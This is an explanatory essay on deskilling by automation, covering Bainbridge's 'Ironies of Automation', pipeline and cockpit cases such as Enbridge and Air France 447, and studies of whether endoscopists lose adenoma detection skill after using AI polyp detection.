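# Deskilling by automation: skill fade from the cockpit to AI-assisted colonoscopy

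## Why automating a task can weaken the people who must take it over

Deskilling by automation is the loss of skill in a person or a workforce because a machine does a task that people used to do. It matters most where people remain responsible for the task and must watch the machine and take over when it fails or meets a situation it cannot handle, perhaps after months or years of hardly doing the work themselves. Researchers have worried about this since at least 1980, first in process plants and cockpits and now also in work with artificial intelligence (AI), such as endoscopy with software that marks suspected polyps.

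On the evening of 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Leak-detection software displayed an alarm to the operators in Edmonton, Canada, within minutes, but people had to decide what the alarm meant. An analyst blamed column separation, a break in the flow of oil inside an intact pipe, and the operators twice restarted the pumps. The restarts accounted for 81 percent of the roughly 843,000 gallons spilled. Nobody running the line recognised the rupture for more than 17 hours, until a gas company technician phoned to report oil on the ground.

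The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) that few of the operators and shift leads involved had ever encountered a rupture, and most knew leaks mainly from annual simulated exercises. They were used to harmless alarms from column separation. Operators had to requalify every three years, but supervisors and analysts did not have to show that they were still proficient, and the supervisor on call knew too little to challenge the analyst. The investigators also faulted teamwork and procedures. Nobody had measured whether these people had once been better at spotting ruptures, so the case is evidence that they were unprepared but not, by itself, that their skills had declined.

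### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automating a task can weaken the competent people who must take it over. The five-page paper appeared in the control-engineering journal *Automatica*. She based her argument on earlier studies of process operators and pilots rather than a new experiment. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect.

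She began with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures. People who had collected them were reluctant to publish, partly because the origin of an error is open to dispute. The operator is also left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how a person would manage them.

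The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has failed.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice tends to make it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge held that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that the fine judgment of how far and when to move a control suffers most. Someone who has spent years monitoring an automated process may therefore be a novice again when they have to take over. They must wait to see what each action does, and when the readings look odd, they canneasily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged a correction. Each misjudged correction then requires another, which adds to their workload.

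People usually take over because something is wrong with the process, so routine actions may not work. Bainbridge concluded that they then need above-average skill and a below-average workload.

A cruise ship accident followed this script closely, according to Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review that borrows Bainbridge's title. Barry Strauch, a retired NTSB investigator, had worked on the case. The ship's captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, and then raised its steering limit to silence alarms. They handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn too sharply, the mate switched the system off and steered by hand, and each correction made the swings larger. The ship heeled to 24 degrees and 298 people suffered injuries. I̶t̶ ̶

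is doubtful that rusty steering was the whole cause, though. The mate did not know what settings the captains had chosen, and a well-practised helmsman might have been just as puzzled.

Diagnosis depends on knowledge, and Bainbridge argued that people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, such as a school subject they once passed an exam in. She also argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practical exercises has little lasting effect. She cited no study for the decay of physical skill, but later work supports the general claim that skills fade without use. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 study by Arthur and colleagues in which unused skills decayed faster for cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than for physical ones.

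The damage may also be delayed. The first people to monitor a newly automated plant had previously run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that they were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a study that recruits only people who learned the task before it was automated will probably understate the long-run loss.

Even a fully skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Someone in control keeps a mental picture of the plant, made up of predictions and decisions already made, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within seconds of an automatic system's failure does not have that time.

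Laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950 have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

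Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task. When a decision can be fully specified, a computer can make it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far they can rely on the monitor's judgement.

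### Her remedies and their limits

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some wanted to, and at one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual. She thought that operators find a boring but responsible job more bearable partly because they know they can take over.

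Where hands-on control is not possible, she recommended simulators. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a high-fidelity one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to build general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and the operator must fill in what they omit. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, arguing that work as people do it always differs from work as planners imagine it, and that departing from the rules in a non-standard situation is sometimes safer.

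Better displays help up to a point. A screen can show the values a process should have, but operators will not watch it if the control system almost never fails, and a computer that can generate the right values could do the monitoring itself. Operators used to such a screen may also struggle without it in an emergency. Bainbridge wondered whether operators learn less about the plant from a display that is very easy to read, because they never have to think about what it shows.

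Where stopping a plant is simple and cheap, she preferred that the system shut itself down rather than hand control to an operator. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. For failures that develop within seconds, she demanded a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

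Regulators have turned part of this into rules. Gan and Gan report that a licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year. Counting shifts is a rough measure of practice, since a quiet shift involves little diagnosis. The tests are closer to what Bainbridge asked for.

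Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in. Where alarms are frequent, operators get practice in their ordinary work. Gan and Gan reach a related result with a mathematical model of an organisation that pays for human skill and also uses an automated checker to find errors. A better checker makes extra skill worth less while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors in normal running, against 86.8 percent for the one with the weakest. When the checker first fails, the first organisation detects 21.5 percent and the second 75.0 percent. These figures come from assumptions, not from observed workers, but they illustrate how reserves of skill can run down without anyone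 being careless, since the managers in the model foresee the loss and accept it.

### Separating skill fade from other failures

People who work with a machine can perform badly for several reasons. *Skill fade*, one route to deskilling, is the loss of an existing ability through lack of practice. *Failure to acquire a skill* happens when a learner relies on the machine from the start and never builds the ability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes the two for users of AI agents, and *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) calls the second "never-skilling".

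*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation complacency* is watching a task less closely because the machine usually handles it well. Writers distinguish the two in different ways. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) treats complacency as a general expectation that the technology will work and bias as relying on it without checking, and traces both to excessive trust. Both can occur without a loss of skill. Experts show automation bias too, and according to a 2010 review cited by Gan and Gan, training and instructions had not prevented it.

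The remedies differ, so it matters which problem one has. More manual practice should help a person whose skill has faded, but may do little for one who can do the task well and defers to the machine anyway. The problems also leave different traces in a test:

| Problem | With the machine off | With the machine on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill fade | Worse than the same person's earlier results | Can look normal while the machine works |
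| Failure to acquire a skill | Never reaches the level of people who learned without the machine | Can look normal while the machine works |
| Automation bias | No decline | The person repeats the machine's errors |
| Automation complacency | No decline | The person overlooks faults, especially after a long good run |
| No current picture of the process | Poor just after takeover, better once the person has had time to look | Hidden until a sudden takeover |

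A study could separate them by measuring unaided performance before people start using the machine, at intervals while they use it, and again after a period without it. The baseline shows whether there was a skill to lose. The later tests show how fast the skill fades and whether practice brings it back. Results with the machine on cannot replace these tests because, as Gan and Gan point out, a person may perform better with a tool today while learning less from the work. Aided sessions are still useful for testing who catches deliberately planted machine errors.

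The study also needs a comparison group that does the same work without the machine over the same period. Otherwise a change in case difficulty, workload or effort could be mistaken for a loss of skill. Random assignment to the two groups would be best. Learners need to be compared with people who trained unaided. Each unaided test also gives participants some practice, so frequent testing may slow the decline it is meant to detect.

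Gan and Gan find no study that fully isolates the link between reduced practice and weaker unaided detection, even for airline pilots and endoscopists, the two groups with the most direct evidence.

### What remains unresolved

Strauch concluded that Bainbridge's ironies were still unresolved after more than three decades and would probably remain so. No developer can guarantee a system free of anomalies, so regulators and the public will insist on a human operator, who will face the problems she described. Monitoring is his clearest example. In accidents in 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews let automation control the plane's speed and then failed to notice that the speed was wrong, even though investigators had published the lessons of the earlier accidents.

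Her remedies had mixed success. The airline in the 2013 accident told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Strauch blamed cost for much of the shortfall in training, since training brings in no revenue and companies seldom provide more than the rules require. In the Enbridge case, simulator exercises had become routine and did not prepare staff for the rupture they faced. Strauch added an irony of his own, that automation can hide a weakness the operator had all along. A captain who crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had twice failed qualifying flight examinations before passing, and usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches.

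Strauch's evidence comes largely from accidents, where takeover or monitoring went wrong, so it doesn't show how often operators stepped in successfully or how many accidents the machines prevented. He acknowledged that accidents had become less frequent in aviation, refining and nuclear power. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote in 2017, the most recent fatal airliner crashes there had been in 2013 and 2009. He attributed this to more reliable equipment and better procedures, oversight and training.

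That record supports the best reply to Bainbridge, which is that a machine that fails rarely enough can make a system safer overall even if its operators get worse. Gan and Gan's illustration allows a rough estimate of how rare the failures must be. Suppose errors arrive at a steady rate, all do equal harm, and detection during a failure stays at its initial low level. The organisation with the best checker and staff whose skills have faded misses fewer errors in total as long as its checker is out of action less than about 19 percent of the time. In the model, staff begin to relearn at once, which would raise that threshold.

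I think this reply succeeds against anyone who takes skill fade alone as a reason to reject automation.

It is weaker where harm is concentrated in the failures, because the equal-harm assumption does not hold there. One missed fault in a reactor or an aircraft can do more harm than is prevented by catching many small errors on ordinary days. An organisation may therefore want a minimum level of human detection during any failure, regardless of the average outcome. In Gan and Gan's illustration, keeping staff able to catch at least half of all errors during a failure adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the best one.

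## Manual and cognitive flying skills among airline pilots

On a modern airliner, automated systems share the work that pilots once did alone. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates how to steer the aircraft and displays cues on the main screen, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow them. The flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from waypoint to waypoint along the route the crew entered before departure. An alerting system monitors the instruments and displays a warning when one fails. *Raw-data flying* is flying by hand from the basic instruments, without the flight director's cues.

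The autopilot, autothrottle and flight director mainly replace hand-eye work. The flight management computer and the alerting system replace mental work, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and deciding which instrument to believe. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade. Studies of pilots suggest that the mental skills fade more easily, though manual skills also lose some precision.

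### Flying without the computers

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying and tested them after four months without flying. According to Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned to do so thoroughly, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, had declined significantly. Licensing rules follow the same pattern. A pilot can legally make a private flight in good visibility after almost two years away, but one who wants to fly on instruments can be inactive for only six months.

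Airline pilots differ in that they fly all the time, but much of the work is automated. Casner and colleagues tested 16 volunteers, all working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, in a simulator at a NASA research centre. They had an average of 17,844 flying hours. Another 747 pilot acted as co-pilot, following their instructions but never pointing out mistakes. The volunteers flew with full automation, then with the flight director but no autopilot, and then on raw data. All 16 had practised raw-data flying extensively in their early training, but only two said they still did so at least sometimes.

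The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or let the course needle reach the end of its scale. By that measure, the pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, they went off course once in 96 hand-flown attempts. They had more trouble holding speed, especially in the missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. In that phase, they made speed errors in 14 of 64 hand-flown attempts.

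The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, a skill none of them had kept up. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment, but they lost track of their place in the flight. Four failed to begin a descent that they had read aloud from the chart. Four did not set the final approach course and flew at least two nautical miles to the side of the point where they should have broken off the landing. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the task without these errors.

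For the last test the researchers secretly disabled the alerting system and made instruments fail:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
| False airspeed on every display | 100% | 94% | 94% flew until the stall warning sounded | 94% |

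The pilots noticed the faults but often failed to act on them. In the airspeed failure, 15 of 16 set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. No cockpit display showed a correct airspeed, so even a well-practised pilot might have set off the warning once. The repeat warnings are better evidence of difficulty. Half the pilots had no more than two, and the other half had between 4 and 13. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Pilots who had practised handling confusing instrument readings at their airline did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

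About every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With full automation, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their mental skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing or think about something else while it runs.

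That is plausible, but the correlations support it only weakly. With 16 pilots, the 95 percent confidence interval around the navigation figure runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The experimenters also sampled thoughts in the simulator, not over years of airline flying. A pilot whose mind wanders may miss things that day without having lost any skill, which would be closer to complacency than to skill fade.

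### How precise is good enough?

A larger study seems to contradict the reassuring result on hand skills. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets fly a raw-data approach using an instrument landing system. The system's radio beams mark the runway's centreline and the correct descent path. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or the time since flight school.

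An earlier study, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The simulator recorded how far each pilot drifted from the beams, measured in dots marked on the cockpit display. Licensing rules allow a deviation of one dot. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded that limit, and the captains' typical error was more than twice the first officers'. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6.

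These results are compatible because Casner counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, well beyond one dot, so a pilot could fail Haslbeck's test and pass Casner's. Even so, 20 of the 27 long-haul captains stayed within the licensing limit. Sampling may have added to the difference, since Casner's pilots volunteered while Haslbeck's airline scheduled nearly all of its pilots to take part. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that volunteers tend to be more skilled. Most experienced pilots can probably still fly an approach by hand, but those who seldom do it fly less precisely.

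Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, found a similar effect of recent practice within a single short-haul airline. He had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly a raw-data approach with one engine shut down, and examiners judged 22 percent of the pilots tolerable but notably weak. Total flying hours did not predict performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily, with a correlation of −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed. Of the roughly 70 performance measures Ebbatson tested, twelve showed a significant effect, all in the expected direction, compared with about four expected by chance. The effect is probably real, though any single result could still be luck.

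*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports the harshest grades. Gillen, an airline captain, studied 30 US airline pilots who flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport licence and 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected. Average grades ranged from 3.2 for take-off to below 2.4 for holding, a set circling pattern that pilots almost never fly on raw data. Every pilot had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data.

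Gillen concluded that the pilots in the study had a false sense of confidence. That is partly right, but 79 percent of them also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined, and 77 percent of Ebbatson's pilots said the same of their manual flying. Many pilots seem to know that their skills have declined but to underestimate how much.

Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of widebody aircraft, who make few landings, and pilots of narrowbody aircraft, who make many. This is only weak evidence against Haslbeck's result, because Gillen had just 12 widebody pilots and used a five-point scale, and so could easily have missed a difference that continuous recordings of 126 pilots would show.

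### Is automation the cause?

None of these studies measured the same pilots before and after they moved to automated aircraft, so they cannot show that the pilots lost skill. In the long-haul comparison, both groups fly highly automated aircraft, so automation alone cannot explain why the long-haul pilots do worse. Long-haul pilots also make fewer landings, and in the 57-pilot study they were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

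Ebbatson's result could partly reflect reverse causation. His pilots had some choice about when to disconnect the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may choose to disconnect it more often.

A comparison between pilots of automated and conventional aircraft would be more relevant. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 1995 simulator study by Veillette in which pilots used to automated cockpits strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path than pilots used to conventional ones. But airlines do not assign pilots to aircraft types at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Ebbatson proposed testing pilots repeatedly as they moved from conventional to automated aircraft, which would provide a baseline for each pilot's skills.

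The causal claim therefore depends on two findings, that pilots who practise less fly less well and that automation gives them less practice. Mengelkoch's experiment supports the first for mental skills, because it tested the same pilots before and after a break. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, supports the second with operational data showing that pilots fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing. Together these findings make it likely that automation has weakened pilots' unaided performance, though they don't show by how much.

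### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and stalled. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

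On the night of the crash, the co-pilots seem to have lacked the skills that mattered most because they had never acquired them, more than because the skills had faded. They had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the warning expected. The report does give some support to the view, often heard, that the crash proves automation had eroded the pilots' skills. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had trained from scratch for airline work, had poor flying ability.

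The BEA concluded that the disconnection startled the co-pilots and that their cooperation soon broke down. Simulator sessions had not prepared them for such a surprise, because trainees more or less know which failure is coming. Surprise could have made even a pilot with excellent manual flying skills react badly in the first seconds.

The displays made the situation harder to understand. The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message to tell the crew. The flight director's cues vanished and reappeared, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose. Later the measured speed fell so low that the system rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose back up.

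The investigators did not estimate how much each factor contributed. They found that other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, which makes it hard to attribute the crash to two unusually weak pilots.

Other crews have taken over successfully. Gillen mentions two instrument failures within ten years at one airline that forced crews to fly on raw data, and both crews landed safely. Ebbatson notes that in 2008 another A330 suddenly pitched nose-down in cruise because of a computer fault, and the crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand.

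### Getting pilots to practise

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic now encourage manual flying but do not want airlines to give up automation. In its June 2025 bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) credits automation with a substantial part of the overall improvement in flight safety, because it makes routine procedures more precise and leaves crews more time to monitor the flight. These benefits are a good reason to keep using automation, but they are not evidence that pilots have kept their skills.

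The FAA and EASA differ over how freely pilots should practise hand-flying. The FAA advises airlines to encourage it on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival and potentially for the entire flight. It wants the captain to judge when conditions are suitable. EASA is more cautious and asks airlines to assess carefully when practice is safe, considering factors such as weather, traffic and workload. Both agencies' guidance is advisory. European airlines' own policies range from using full automation except during take-off and landing to disconnecting it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

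The FAA also advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The studies so far have not established a minimum amount. Ebbatson's result suggests that manual flying in the past month matters, but does not show how many approaches are enough.

Advice to practise manual flying does little if pilots are afraid to follow it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article from a training-industry publisher, describes a survey of just over 20 airlines that the researcher Sunjoo Advani presented at a conference in late 2025. Respondents wrote that many airlines discourage or prohibit manual practice on passenger flights. They also wrote that pilots fear flight-data monitoring, in which an airline searches recorded flight data for deviations from normal limits. Pilots who fly by hand are more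 likely to deviate, and they do not want to look like "the bad guys". Less experienced pilots reportedly practise least.

The answers came from training managers and chief pilots, 30 percent of whom admitted that they knew little about their own pilots' manual proficiency. The survey is therefore useful for understanding policy but is poor evidence of a "crisis" in skill. Its findings also show a problem with EASA's advice that airlines use flight-data monitoring to check whether manual practice is causing larger deviations. If pilots expect to be blamed for those deviations, the monitoring will discourage them from practising.

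Hand-flying alone will not fix the weaknesses that Casner found in navigation and diagnosis. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but follows the flight director's cues, with the route still on the map display, gets little practice at either. The FAA links manual-flying errors in abnormal events to weak cognitive skills and recommends training pilots with unexpected scenarios. Casner and colleagues suggested using computer-based simulators or having crews follow the automation's work more actively during normal flights, neither of which would add a deviation to an airline's records. But the researchers doubted that people can stay focused on a system that almost never fails, and they called for a study of whether better monitoring is possible.

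## Detection by endoscopists before and after routine AI use

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching the lining for growths called polyps. Many polyps are harmless, but one type, the adenoma, can become cancer, so the doctor removes it. The *adenoma detection rate* (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Computer-aided detection* (CADe) is AI that draws a box around anything in the live image that looks like a polyp. The doctor still has to steer the camera, expose the folds of the bowel and decide whether each box contains a polyp.

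### A fall at four Polish centres

The main evidence for deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres installed CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before installation with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after installation, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

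Before AI was installed, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent). Afterwards, the rate in unaided procedures was 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (interval 0.53 to 0.89). With AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 procedures, which is also below the starting rate, though that gap could be due to chance.

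The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate in unaided procedures before and after the AI was installed (0.062 and 0.063 per procedure). They found six cancers before and eight after. The decline therefore seems to involve mainly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

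### Did the doctors lose skill?

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer. Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. But the records gave no reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment could not account for every difference between the patients. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, also notes in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time. A doctor who withdraws the camera faster is likely to find fewer adenomas.

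A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested the heavier workload could have lowered detection. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic procedures, so some of the increase may have replaced screening work. It may matter more that patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas to find.

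The results with AI fit that explanation. In *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 randomised trials, ENDO-AID, the system the Polish centres used, raised ADR by 26 percent relative to unaided colonoscopy. If the patients had stayed the same and the system had worked as well as in the trials, the Polish doctors should have found adenomas in about 36 percent of AI-assisted procedures, but they found them in 25.3 percent. Either they had become worse even with AI on, or their patients had fewer adenomas. The AI-assisted rate was still 13 percent higher than the unaided rate in the same months. That is close to the low end of the trial estimate and roughly as expected if the patients had changed and the doctors had not.

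Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good periods to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres with the highest starting rates, 39.7 and 29.4 percent. The paper's counts imply falls of only 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. Regression to the mean could explain why rates fell most at the centres that started highest. It explains the overall fall less well, because the four centres were not chosen for having had a good quarter.

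Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI for about half of their patients. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to seeing the AI's boxes may search less actively when there are none. This would be closer to automation complacency than to skill fade, and the doctor might recover by paying more attention. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that over-reliance makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without AI.

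An eye-tracking experiment gives this idea some support. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 doctors and nurses, about half of them novices. Each participant watched the videos once with CADe and once without, three weeks apart. With CADe, their eyes travelled a median of 233 centimetres instead of 249, and in videos without a polyp, 330 instead of 369. They also mistook normal lining for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos rather than four. But they found 16 of the 17 polyps both with and without CADe, and they were no faster with it.

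People seem to search less widely when the software is on. This habit could explain the Polish result only if it persisted on days when the software is off, which Troya and colleagues did not test.

### Did earlier trials overstate the benefit of AI?

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised ADR by 8.1 points, and suggest that the trials may overstate the gain. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and become worse at examining the others, the unaided group's rate falls below that of ordinary colonoscopy, which makes AI look better. In the Polish data, a comparison limited to the months after installation would show a gain of 2.9 points from AI, although the AI-assisted rate was 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate before AI arrived.

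Zhou objects that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using AI. A trial that randomises hospitals rather than patients largely avoids this problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports such a trial in the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. ADR rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 randomly selected facilities that received CADe and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 control facilities, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points.

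Weakened control groups therefore cannot explain the whole benefit of AI. They might explain some of it, since 4.9 is less than 8.1, but the gain may also have been smaller because VA doctors already had a high detection rate and could leave the device off. The trial did not settle whether they became worse at working without it.

### Studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and used a running total to track whether detection was rising or falling. Unaided detection improved among doctors who had started with an ADR of at least 25 percent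 and showed no significant change among the rest.

This is reassuring about long-term use, because doctors at the centre kept working both with and without AI, as in Poland. But they gained experience over the three years, which could have hidden a modest harmful effect. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and its team included developers of the CADe system.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often without CADe, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that CADe distracts doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, the matching may have failed to balance the two groups of patients. That would weaken comparisons between CADe and unaided procedures, but would matter less for the trend in unaided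 detection over time.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, contrasts it with the Polish study but misdescribes the Polish one. It reports a decline after CADe was withdrawn, "especially among less experienced endoscopists". All 19 Polish doctors were experienced, and the Polish paper reports no such pattern. The centres also hadn't withdrawn CADe and were still using it on other days. Budzyń and two co-authors later used the same loose wording about withdrawal in a reply to letters.

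A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did test what happens after CADe is withdrawn. Its 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

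The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of procedures before CADe, 26.7 percent during its use and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, who had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for patient differences, the less experienced doctors' improvement with CADe was significant, but it almost disappeared once they stopped using it. Neither group showed a lasting gain or loss.

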